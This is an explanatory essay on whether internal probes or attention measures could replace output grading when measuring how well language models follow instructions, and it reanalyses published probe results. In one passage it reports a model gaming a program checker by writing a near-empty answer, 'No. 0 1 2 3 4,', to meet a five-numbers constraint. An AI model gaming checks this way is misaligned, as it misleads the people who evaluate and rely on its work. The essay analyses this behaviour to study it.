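# Whether internal signals could replace output grading in measuring instruction following

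## What adherence is and the two ways of measuring it

Research on instruction following studies how reliably large language models write text that does what a request asked. Researchers nearly always measure this by grading the text. In a smaller body of work since about 2024, some researchers have instead recorded the numbers a model computes while it processes the request and writes its answer, and looked in them for signs of whether the answer follows the instruction.

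The prompt "Write a CV. Do not use the word *experience*" can illustrate both ways of measuring adherence. It contains a task, writing the CV, and a constraint, which is a single requirement that someone can check or judge. Adherence means only that the response does what the constraint asked, regardless of the response's quality. An excellent CV with the heading "Work experience" therefore does not adhere. The constraint is one instance of an instruction type, "leave out these words", and combining other tasks with other words produces more prompts of the same type.

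### Grading the output

A few lines of code can check whether a model's CV avoids the word "experience". The program searches the text for that string, and the response passes if there is no match. A string search can't check for a formal tone, so a judge, either a person or a second language model, has to read the response and decide. Both methods make mistakes, and even for the string search, the programmer has to decide whether "experienced" should count. But both grade the finished text without access to the model's internals.

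Most studies that look for adherence inside models take their labels from IFEval or from prompts adapted from it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* as a set of 541 prompts whose constraints a simple program can verify. The constraints come in 25 types, in nine groups such as keywords, length, language, letter case and punctuation. Some types forbid certain words or any commas, while others require a minimum number of sentences, output in JSON (a data format) or an exact closing phrase. To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

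IFEval scores responses at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately, while prompt-level accuracy gives credit only when the response meets every constraint in the prompt. The two scores can differ by several percentage points. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 647 of IFEval's 834 constraints (77.6%) but fully satisfied only 380 of its 541 prompts (70.2%). Each level also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version tries every combination of removing markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any of the eight resulting texts passes. "Adherent according to IFEval" can therefore mean four different things, and a study that uses IFEval's labels has to choose one. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through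 Activation Steering* (2024), which alters a model's internal state to make it follow instructions better, uses the loose version.

The 834 constraints average about 33 per type, which is little data for training a classifier. Fitting on the test prompts would also leak information about the test. The steering study avoided this by fitting on a separate set of prompts, generated by pairing IFEval's base requests with descriptions of the constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside two other benchmarks: IFBench, which is newer and harder and has 58 constraint types checked by program, and FollowBench, whose constraints on matters like style and situation need a strong language model as judge.

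### Reading the model's state

Internal measurement can begin before the model has written the CV. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector information from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and the result of a further computation on that token alone. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in full.

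Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. A 500-token CV therefore produces about 65 million numbers at the layer outputs alone.

A probe ignores nearly all of them. It takes one vector h, from one layer at one token, and computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The form is a general one (*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it to predict something other than adherence). For the CV, the score would be an estimate of the probability that the response leaves the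 word out.

The values of w and b are learned from labeled data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method as training a separate classifier to predict a property from a model's representations, using a dataset labeled for that property. Here the labels come from grading outputs. A researcher has the model answer several hundred prompts that each forbid a word, runs the string search on every response, and fits w and b so that scores are high where the response passed and low where it failed. The probe can then score a new case without a string search, but its weights still depend on the results of the earlier searches.

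Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, compute w without fitting. They average the activations over a few texts that adhere to a rule and over a few that violate it, and use the difference between the two averages as w. They can do this with ten labelled pairs, but they use more labelled cases to choose the layer and the cut-off.

Labels also differ in whose text they describe. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, had a Llama model write recipes for 900 dishes, searched each recipe for five banned ingredients, and trained probes to predict which ones that same model would leave out. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, collected texts from four models and from existing datasets and ran them through the model under study. They created violations by pairing texts with different prompts, so that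 a correct 20-word sentence became the wrong answer to a prompt asking for five words. Agarwal's labels therefore record what a model did, while Rocchetti and Ferrara's record whether a text fits a prompt, often a text that the model under study did not write. A probe could predict one kind of label well and the other poorly.

Attention weights are the other candidate. Each layer contains several attention heads, and at every step each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far; a token with more weight contributes more to what the head adds. If a model halfway through the CV puts almost no weight on the tokens of "Do not use the word *experience*", one might suspect that the word is about to turn up. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, turn the suspicion into a number. They mark the set C of prompt tokens that state the constraint, average the attention weights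 over all heads in a layer, and then average over the marked tokens:

constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j, summing over the tokens j in C

with a_j for the head-averaged weight on token j and |C| for the number of marked tokens. Averaging over layers as well gives one value for each token that the model writes, so the 500-token CV yields a trace of 500 values. These values tend to sink as the response grows, simply because the same total weight has more tokens to cover.

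*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) gives a formula that compares attention to a constraint with chance. The formula takes the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of a head's attention, then divides the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole context. If a 10-token context contains a 2-token constraint, and 1 of those 2 tokens is among the 4 that hold half the attention, the score is 0.25 divided by 0.2, or 1.25. That is 25% higher than expected from the constraint's length.

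Both formulas can be computed without graded responses, but they require knowing which tokens state the constraint. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify them. IFEval prompts often combine the task and the constraint, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) had to rewrite them to separate the two. Graded responses are still needed to decide whether a value such as 1.25 counts as a pass.

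### Scoring the scores

The usual measure for such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adherent case scores higher than a randomly chosen violation, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a probe scores two CVs that adhere at 0.9 and 0.4, and two that contain the forbidden word at 0.6 and 0.2. The adherent CV scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an adherent CV with a violating one, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

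Only the order counts. Halve all four scores and the AUROC is still 0.75, although every CV now scores below 0.5.

AUROC can also be high simply because a test mixes constraints of different difficulty. The recipes in Agarwal's study left out garlic 19% of the time and heavy cream 94% of the time. These are base rates, the share of responses that adhere within one group. Suppose we ignore activations and score every heavy-cream case 1 and every garlic case 0. On a hundred dishes of each, this score would reach an AUROC of about 0.88. Within either ingredient, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every recipe would get the same score.

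### Three jobs, three moments

Measuring adherence can mean judging each response or estimating the share of responses that adhere, and the same four CVs show the difference. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe passes the CVs that scored 0.9 and 0.6 and fails the other two, and half of these verdicts are wrong. Its estimate that 50% of the CVs adhere is still exactly right, because the two errors cancel. A probe can therefore estimate a rate correctly even when many of its verdicts on single responses are wrong. Benchmark results are rates, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also uses a rate to measure how hard each constraint is, namely the share of all responses that follow it.

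Forecasting means predicting, before the model starts writing, whether the CV will follow the instructions. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses internal states this way, as an early warning for several kinds of behaviour, including format errors. A score taken at the end of the prompt can give at most a probability, because models usually select tokens partly at random. The same prompt can produce a compliant CV on the first try and a violation on the second, even though the activations at the end of the prompt are identical. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which probes for whether a model will succeed at a task, therefore trains some probes on yes-or-no outcomes, evaluated by AUROC, and others on success rates, evaluated by rank correlation.

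What a signal can be used for depends partly on when someone reads it. Rocchetti and Ferrara read activations at the marker tokens between the prompt and the response, throughout the body of the response, and at the token that ends it. A reading before the response can only support a forecast, or a rate if one averages forecasts over many prompts. Halfway through the CV, a reading could in principle detect a violation that has already happened, in time to stop the model, but the second half hasn't been written yet. At the end token, the model has processed the same complete text that the string search gets, so only then can an internal signal and output grading be compared on equal terms as ways to judge a single response. The attention formulas mostly apply during the body of the response, since they track it as it grows.

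Whether any of these readings could replace output grading, and for which jobs, depends partly on cost. Sadhu and colleagues describe firms in regulated fields that check model outputs against written rules, such as a rule that personal data must be deleted within ninety days. These firms increasingly use a guard model, a separate classifier that has to process every case again. The model's activations already exist by the time the response does, and a probe can score them with a single multiplication of two lists of numbers. An accurate forecast made before the response could also save the cost of generating it. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so this option is available to developers and users of open models but not to outsiders who see only text.

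Internal signals would add little for the CV, since a string search takes almost no compute. They would be more useful for constraints like a formal tone, which no simple program can check. But the labels for training a probe on those constraints have to come from the judges that the probe is supposed to replace.

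## How accurate output grading is and what a substitute must match

If a probe agrees with a grader on 90% of responses, we can't tell how accurate the probe is without knowing how accurate the grader is. Several groups studied grader accuracy in 2025 and 2026, mostly by comparing the verdicts of checkers and model judges with human verdicts. Checkers make few mistakes on simple constraints, and nearly all the known mistakes involve marking an adherent response as a failure. Model judges recognise adherence well but often miss violations.

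### Program checkers

*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior et al., 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 59 instruction types that a program can check, includes the clearest audit. A person regraded 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with 92 of them. In the other eight, the program had failed a response that the person passed, so 8 of the program's 47 fails were mistakes and none of its 53 passes were. Because the sample included only 53 passes, up to about 5% of all passes could still be wrong.

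The eight mistakes had three causes. Five were bullet lists that the checker failed for being too short, although the prompt mentioned no minimum length. Two involved the word "nos", which can be a first-person pronoun (forbidden in those prompts) or a contraction meaning "in the". In the last case, the checker's list of connectives lacked a valid form. These mistakes are systematic, since the same code will also fail other short bullet lists.

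*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found even closer agreement when it compared 19 checkers with hand labels, using 15 to 31 labels per checker. After a bug in one checker was fixed, 18 matched the labels exactly. The other, which tested whether a response names at least two sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses.

Mistakes are much more common when a program has to work out the structure of an answer before checking it. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, audited a checker for Chinese prompts using two AI models, which is weaker evidence than an audit by people. The first auditor found only 30 of 94 "violated" verdicts correct on requirements such as the number of items or the presence of a title. In 49 cases the checker had mismeasured the answer, for example by not recognising a numbered list as a list. In the other 15, the software had misinterpreted the requirement in the prompt.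 A sample of 60 "kept" verdicts contained no measurement errors. When Yuan corrected the checker and rescored the same answers, a 7B Qwen model passed on 209 of 329 prompts, up from 186.

Choosing between strict and loose scoring partly means deciding whether formatting differences should count as failures. In one of Bonás and colleagues' prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to begin its response with the word "Observando". It put the word at the start of a markdown heading, so the first character was "#" and the response failed the strict check. The same thing happened on 13 prompts. IFEval's loose scoring would pass this response because it also checks the text with the first line removed, and that text still begins with "Observando". Which verdict is right depends on the user. Someone reading the formatted page would see the right word first, but a program reading the raw output would get a "#".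 A probe trained on loose labels and tested on strict ones would lose accuracy on these cases even if it predicted the loose labels correctly.

### The same constraint in other words

A model's score can also change with the prompt's wording, even when the checker grades every response correctly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short tasks to answer in an exact number of words, and changed only how the prompt stated the limit. Nine models met the limit 54.9% of the time when told to "Answer using exactly N words", but only 33.8% when told to "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

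Negative wording doesn't explain all of this. A positive sentence with the number at the end brought adherence down to 36.7%. When the constraint was a strict JSON format, models did better with the "avoid" wording than with the plain one (20.6% against 13.1%). People didn't find the wordings different in meaning, either. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" asks for exactly N words, yet models met it 12.2 points less often than the plain version. With the wording "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places in the rankings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 at the top.

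Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured consistency across near-identical prompts. They turned IFEval's prompts into sets of ten close variants by rephrasing the prompt, adding a harmless extra constraint, or changing a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450". A model scored on a set only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only about 78% of the sets, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop for the small model Qwen3-0.6B was 61.8%.

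Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures cluster on particular prompts if the variants are about as hard for it as the originals. Consistency also seems to be partly separate from average accuracy, since Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval but 7th when models had to pass all ten prompts.

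In the word-count experiments, the models' behaviour changed and the checker recorded the change correctly. A substitute would have to register it too. A probe that detects whether a model has understood that the answer must be eight words long might give the same score for both wordings on which the annotators agreed, and miss a 12-point difference in what the models wrote.

### Model judges

Constraints such as tone need a judge, and the best evidence on how accurate judges are comes from Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*. They collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions and labelled whether each response met each constraint, using scripts where these existed and people for the rest. They score judges by F1, which for violations is the harmonic mean of the share of violations that the judge finds and the share of its "violated" verdicts that are correct. The best judge,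 Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.909 on satisfied constraints but only 0.681 on violated ones. People who had not helped to make the labels scored 0.923 and 0.744. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.151 on violations.

Judges fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and situation, where a probe would be most useful. Human labels are also an imperfect target for a substitute. Careful people scored only 0.744 on violations against other people's labels, so a good part of the remaining error is disagreement over what counts as a violation, which no substitute can remove.

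Accuracy alone hides how weak judges are on violations. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met, and tested eleven set-ups of seven judge models on them. Accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, but 555 of the 653 labels were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would score 0.85. Only three of the eleven set-ups beat that. The judges did better by F1 averaged over the three labels, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64, while always answering "met" would score 0.31. They did worst on partly met constraints, which they usually gave full credit.

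The same caution applies to *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, which treats GPT-4o-mini as a reliable judge. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts on 82% and 83% of 250 responses, while the experts agreed with each other on 94%. In the main experiment, however, it marked only about 6% of responses as failing, averaged over the eight constraints it graded. If it failed a similar share of the 250 responses, most of its disagreements with each expert, 17 or 18% of the sample, must have been over responses that it passed and the expert failed.

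Judges can also fail outputs that follow the instructions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) prompted a judge to be conservative when an instruction was vague, then reviewed 20 outputs by hand. The judge had failed half of them, but the review found that all 20 followed the instructions.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the direction of a judge's errors depends on the set-up. In its test, GPT-4.1 judged 820 outputs, of which 391 adhered to their instructions and 429 did not, a true adherence rate of 47.7%. A judge's sensitivity is the share of adherent outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of violations it fails. The table lists both, calculated from the paper's error counts, along with the adherence rate that someone relying on the judge would have reported.

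| How GPT-4.1 graded | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with two examples | 99.5% | 19.1% | 89.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt, tuned automatically | 55.8% | 90.4% | 31.6% |
| Three roles that debate until they agree | 84.7% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| Code for checkable constraints, judge for the rest | 95.4% | 94.6% | 48.3% |

The same model, grading the same outputs, would have put adherence at 90% or at 32%. Judges did worse in this table than they would on tone alone, because eight of the ten instruction types were things like word counts, which GPT-4.1 estimated instead of counting. Su and colleagues' own method, in the last row, avoids this by having the model write a small program for such constraints. The plain prompt is therefore a weak baseline for a probe, and a fair comparison would use the best grader available for each constraint.

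### Measuring adherence and not its companions

Even if a probe agreed better with people, that would not show what it measures. Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and developed the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It names two criteria, convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not agree in the same way with measures of other things.

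The string search for "do not use the word *experience*" hardly needs this theory, because the constraint forbids the string itself. A probe for the same constraint does need it, because the probe responds to some pattern in the activations that accompanied adherence in the training data, and the researcher doesn't know what that pattern is. Suppose that models use the forbidden word more often in CVs for senior managers than in those for school leavers. A probe that detected seniority would then agree fairly well with the string search, and so have some convergent validity, without measuring adherence to the constraint.

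To test discriminant validity, a researcher would hold seniority fixed by having the model write many CVs for the same applicant, then check whether the probe still separates those that contain the word from those that don't. Instruction type should be held fixed too, so the AUROC within each type matters more than the overall figure, as with the garlic and heavy-cream recipes. A probe should also beat simple predictors such as response length.

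*Measuring what Matters* adds the criterion of content validity, which means that the tasks in a test represent all the important aspects of what it measures. By this standard, success in following instructions about keywords and word limits is weak evidence of success with instructions about tone.

Program checkers have a validity problem of their own once people call their scores "instruction following". Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from IFBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question well when it stood alone, and three model judges rated the answer 9.33 out of 10. With the added constraint that the response include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit, and the judges gave it 2.00. Across the leading models that Yoon and colleagues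 tested, those that met more constraints tended to write worse answers. (The interference study whose attention formula appeared earlier concerns a similar conflict between constraints and tasks.)

The checker was right in the narrow sense of adherence used here, because the response does contain five numbers. But the score covers less than its usual name suggests. If empty answers pass more often than full ones, a probe trained on the checker's verdicts may learn to detect empty answers. It would then predict adherence well on IFBench but fail on a model that meets constraints while answering properly.

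### Labels from the grader that the probe would replace

A probe trained on a grader's verdicts can learn the grader's mistakes. If researchers then test the probe on more verdicts from the same grader, they will count those mistakes as correct answers.

If a researcher used the program's verdicts on the Portuguese audit's 100 cases as labels, a score that matched all of those verdicts would have an AUROC of 1, and a score that matched all of the person's verdicts would have an AUROC of about 0.91. Assuming the person was right, the second score would measure adherence better but have the lower AUROC.

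Errors in the labels don't have to end up in the probe, though. Suppose the grader's mistakes are random, in the sense that every adherent response has the same chance of passing and every violation has the same chance of failing. Let p be the true chance that a response with certain activations adheres. The chance that the grader passes it is then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

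As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, q rises whenever p rises. A probe that learns q from enough labels therefore ranks responses in the same order as one that learned p. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, p values of 0.9 and 0.3 give q values of 0.82 and 0.34. These are closer together, but they keep their order and stay on the same sides of 0.5. Although 10% of the labels are wrong, the mistakes average out over many labels, so a probe can be more accurate than the grader that labeled its training data.

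This is the best argument for training on imperfect grades, but it fails when the grading mistakes depend on something the activations also reflect. Bonás and colleagues' checker wrongly failed short bullet lists, and a model's activations very probably carry information about whether it is writing one. Training the probe on more of these labels would only teach it the mistake more thoroughly.

Lee and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much of model judges' error is random. They asked each judge the same question five times with random sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning gave differing answers on only 2.9% of constraints but was wrong on 17.8%, so most of its errors would recur on a second try. Recurring errors could still average out across responses if nothing in the text predicted them, but the judges' tendency to pass partly met constraints suggests that the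 text often does predict them. Llama 3.2 3B gave differing answers on 35.4% of constraints, so averaging would help more with a judge like that.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by taking at least the test labels from a source other than the automatic grader, most directly by having people label a few hundred responses. The probe can still train on automatic grades, but copying the grader's mistakes will then lower its test score.

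Another way to get labels is to choose each label before generating the text. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, tested candidate judges by pairing 500 constraints with 500 tasks and asking strong models for two answers to each pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Only some of the answers were inspected by hand. Rocchetti and Ferrara's mismatched pairs of texts and prompts work similarly. Both methods avoid the grader, but they replace accidental violations with deliberate or artificial ones. A text that a model wrote to break a rule may differ in many ways from one in which the model stopped following the rule halfway through, and a probe could learn features specific to the deliberate violations.

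### How good a forecast can be

Forecasts would have limited accuracy even if every label were correct. Suppose a model follows the instructions in half of a test's prompts 90% of the time and in the other half 50% of the time, and a forecaster knows these probabilities exactly. No score computed before the response could predict the outcome better. The forecaster's AUROC can be calculated in three steps.

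The model adheres in 70% of cases overall, since half the prompts are easy, with 90% adherence, and half are hard, with 50%. Easy prompts account for 45 in 70 (9/14) of the adherent responses, and hard prompts account for 25 in 30 (5/6) of the violations.

If one adherent response and one violation are drawn at random, the forecaster ranks them correctly when the adherent one comes from an easy prompt and the violation from a hard one. This happens with probability 9/14 × 5/6, or 0.536. Their scores tie when both come from prompts of the same difficulty, which happens with probability 9/14 × 1/6 + 5/14 × 5/6, or 0.405.

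Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.536 + 0.202, or about 0.74, which is the best a perfect forecaster can do on this test. If the forecaster had to answer yes or no for each response, it would be right 70% of the time, the same as always answering yes, but its estimate of the adherence rate would still be exactly right.

The ceiling depends on how much the model's chance of obeying varies between prompts. It rises to about 0.95 when the chances are 99% and 10%, and it would be 0.5 if the model obeyed every prompt 70% of the time. An AUROC of 0.74 for a pre-generation score could therefore come from a mediocre probe on one set of prompts or a perfect probe on another. A researcher can find out which by sampling many responses to each prompt, estimating the chances from them, and computing the ceiling for that set.

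Deterministic decoding removes this limit in principle. If the model always selects the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole response, including whether it follows the instruction. Yuan's models worked this way and gave the same answer whenever a prompt was rerun. Adherence could then be predicted perfectly from the prompt, but a probe may not be able to do it. Whether a 500-token CV avoids a word can depend on hundreds of later computation steps, which a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the prompt can't in general reproduce. A probe that reads the finished response has no such limit with either kind of decoding, because the text it scores already exists.

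### Correcting a rate

When a measure's two kinds of error don't cancel out, researchers can still correct its estimate of an adherence rate if they know its sensitivity and specificity. Take a grader or probe with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, slightly worse than GPT-4.1 when it graded by debate. The rate it reports is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

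Suppose a grader passes 80% of the responses that follow an instruction and 30% of those that don't. A model that truly adheres 90% of the time would then score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 75%, which is 15 points too low. A model that adheres 60% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 60%, which is correct only because the two kinds of error cancel at that rate. The measured difference between the models is therefore 15 points instead of 30.

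Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 90%, for the first model and (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 60%, for the second. The correction recovers both rates, but dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error in the reported rate. For GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, the divisor would be only 0.186, and the error would grow more than fivefold.

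The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the weaker model's violations are harder to spot, so the grader's specificity on its responses is 0.3 instead of 0.7. Its reported rate is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 76%. Correcting this with the old specificity of 0.7 gives (0.76 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 92%. The correction has made the error larger, and the model that adheres 60% of the time now appears to be ahead of the one that adheres 90%.

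Graders' error rates appear to differ depending on which model they grade. When Yuan corrected the checker, a 3B model gained 7 passes out of 329, a 7B model gained 23, and a 7B reasoning model gained 29. Wen and colleagues found that judges were worse at ranking responses written by stronger models. There is even less reason to expect equal error rates from probes, because activations differ between models and each model usually needs its own probe.

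Comparing two models by a corrected rate therefore requires estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, using accurately graded responses. Some output grading is still necessary, but combining a probe with a small graded sample may require much less of it than grading every response.

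## Probes that predict adherence before the response

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) trained probes on four models' activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether each response would follow its instruction. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks they had not seen, and Heo and colleagues concluded that models may already "know" at that point whether they will succeed. On instruction types the probes had not seen, the average AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance. The models also followed some instruction types far more often than others, so the probes could have scored well on unseen tasks merely by recognising the instruction type.

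### Five instruction types and the same hundred tasks

IFEval gives each instruction type its own small set of tasks, so a probe trained on it may pick up features of the tasks. Heo and colleagues built a simpler dataset to avoid this. It has five instruction types: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word at least a given number of times, include a number of placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They had GPT-4 write 100 tasks and paired every task with every type, with one constraint per prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a software engineer's CV that includes "skills", "technology" and "career", and another asks for the same CV without "resume", "software", "engineer" or "experience". Because all five types share the same tasks, a probe cannot identify the type from the task alone.

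The four models, released in 2023 and 2024, were Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-2-chat 13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini. They always selected the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so random sampling did not limit how well a probe could predict adherence. IFEval's programs graded the responses using the loose criteria.

Heo and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from three layers at three moments: the end of the prompt, halfway through the response, and the end of the response. They call the end of the prompt the "first token", but a score taken there is a pre-generation score because the model has written nothing yet. To test the probes on new tasks, they trained on 70 of the 100 tasks, tested on the other 30, and repeated this with five random seeds.

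The earliest of the three layers gave the best pre-generation scores, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama-2-7B, 0.83 for Llama-2-13B, 0.74 for Mistral and 0.88 for Phi-3. Later layers were usually slightly worse, but Phi-3's score dropped to 0.65 at the last one. Halfway through the response, the AUROCs were 0.54 to 0.58. At the end they rose to between 0.72 and 0.86, slightly below the pre-generation score for every model.

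A probe that detected violations should do better once there is text to read than before the first word, so these results would be strange for a measure of adherence. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle of a response mostly carry information about the next token. This could explain the dip in the middle, but not why the probe did no better on the finished response than on the prompt.

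### Unseen instruction types

Heo and colleagues checked whether the probes relied on a signal common to all instructions by training them on four types and testing them on the fifth. Averaged over the types, the pre-generation AUROC at the earliest layer was 0.52 for Llama-2-7B, 0.56 for Llama-2-13B, 0.50 for Mistral and 0.55 for Phi-3. The probes did best on instructions to include keywords, scoring 0.63 to 0.68 in Llama-2-13B and Phi-3, depending on the layer. In that case, one of the four training types was instructions to use a word several times, which is nearly the same request.

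Four types are few to generalise from, so Heo and colleagues repeated the test with 23 types in eight categories, with 20 tasks per type. The averages were again near chance, from 0.44 to 0.57 at the earliest layer. Scores for single categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 across models and layers, but the extreme values come from very few cases. Mistral's probe scored 0.94 on the punctuation category, where the prompts forbid commas, but Mistral followed only 6% of these prompts, or one or two out of 20. Llama-2-13B's probe scored 0.12 on answering in a given language, which the model did 10% of the time, or about twice.

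Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no "global" direction in activation space that represents adherence to every kind of instruction. Rocchetti and Ferrara, who probe finished responses, cite the same work as evidence for a dedicated instruction-following dimension, but its results on unseen instruction types suggest otherwise.

### What the instruction type alone would predict

Pairing every task with every type removes the influence of the task, but it doesn't make the types equally easy. These are the shares of responses that followed each type, as Heo and colleagues report them:

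| Instruction type | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a word several times | 86% | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| Include keywords | 79% | 87% | 86% | 94% |
| Include placeholders | 76% | 80% | 51% | 87% |
| End with an exact phrase | 24% | 17% | 27% | 14% |
| Avoid keywords | 19% | 28% | 36% | 32% |

A predictor could ignore activations and score each prompt by the success rate for its type. Heo and colleagues don't report the AUROC of such a predictor, so the calculation below derives it from their success rates.

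For Llama-2-7B, the unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/102, so each type apparently had 102 responses. In the order of the table, 88, 81, 78, 24 and 19 of them adhered, and 14, 21, 24, 78 and 83 did not. That makes 290 adherent responses and 220 violations, or 63,800 possible pairs of one of each. The predictor ranks a pair correctly whenever the adherent response belongs to a type with a higher success rate than the violation's type:

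- The 88 adherent responses to "use a word several times" outrank the 206 violations of the other four types, which gives 18,128 pairs.
- The 81 for "include keywords" outrank the 185 violations of the three types with lower rates, for 14,985 pairs.
- The 78 for "include placeholders" outrank 161 violations, for 12,558 pairs.
- The 24 for "end with an exact phrase" outrank 83 violations, for 1,992 pairs.
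- The 19 for "avoid keywords" outrank none.

The total is 47,663 pairs. In another 8,254 pairs, both responses belong to the same type and tie. Each tie counts as half a pair, which adds 4,127. The AUROC is therefore 51,790 divided by 63,800, or 0.81. The probe's AUROC was 0.77.

The same calculation for the other models gives similar results:

| Model | Probe, unseen tasks | Success rate of the type alone | Probe, unseen types |
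|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

For all four models, the type alone predicts adherence at least as well as the probe. The models also rank in the same order in both columns. We would expect this matching order if the probes mainly recognised types, because the AUROC would then be highest for the model whose success rates differ most between types.

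The gaps between the columns are too small to show that the probes were worse than a predictor that uses only five success rates. The probes' results varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between random seeds, and the predictor has a slight advantage because its rates come from the same responses that it ranks. Overfitting could also make a probe that recognises types do slightly worse. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, but 70 tasks with five types make only 350 training examples. A probe with so many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data as well as the types, which adds noise to its scores on new prompts.

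### How much depends on pooling

The comparison assumes that Heo and colleagues pooled the five types when they trained and tested the probes, with equal numbers of each, and that the success rates describe the responses that supplied the probes' labels. For three of the models, the average of the five rates matches the overall success rate that the paper gives elsewhere. For Phi-3, the average is 65%, but the overall rate given is 71%.

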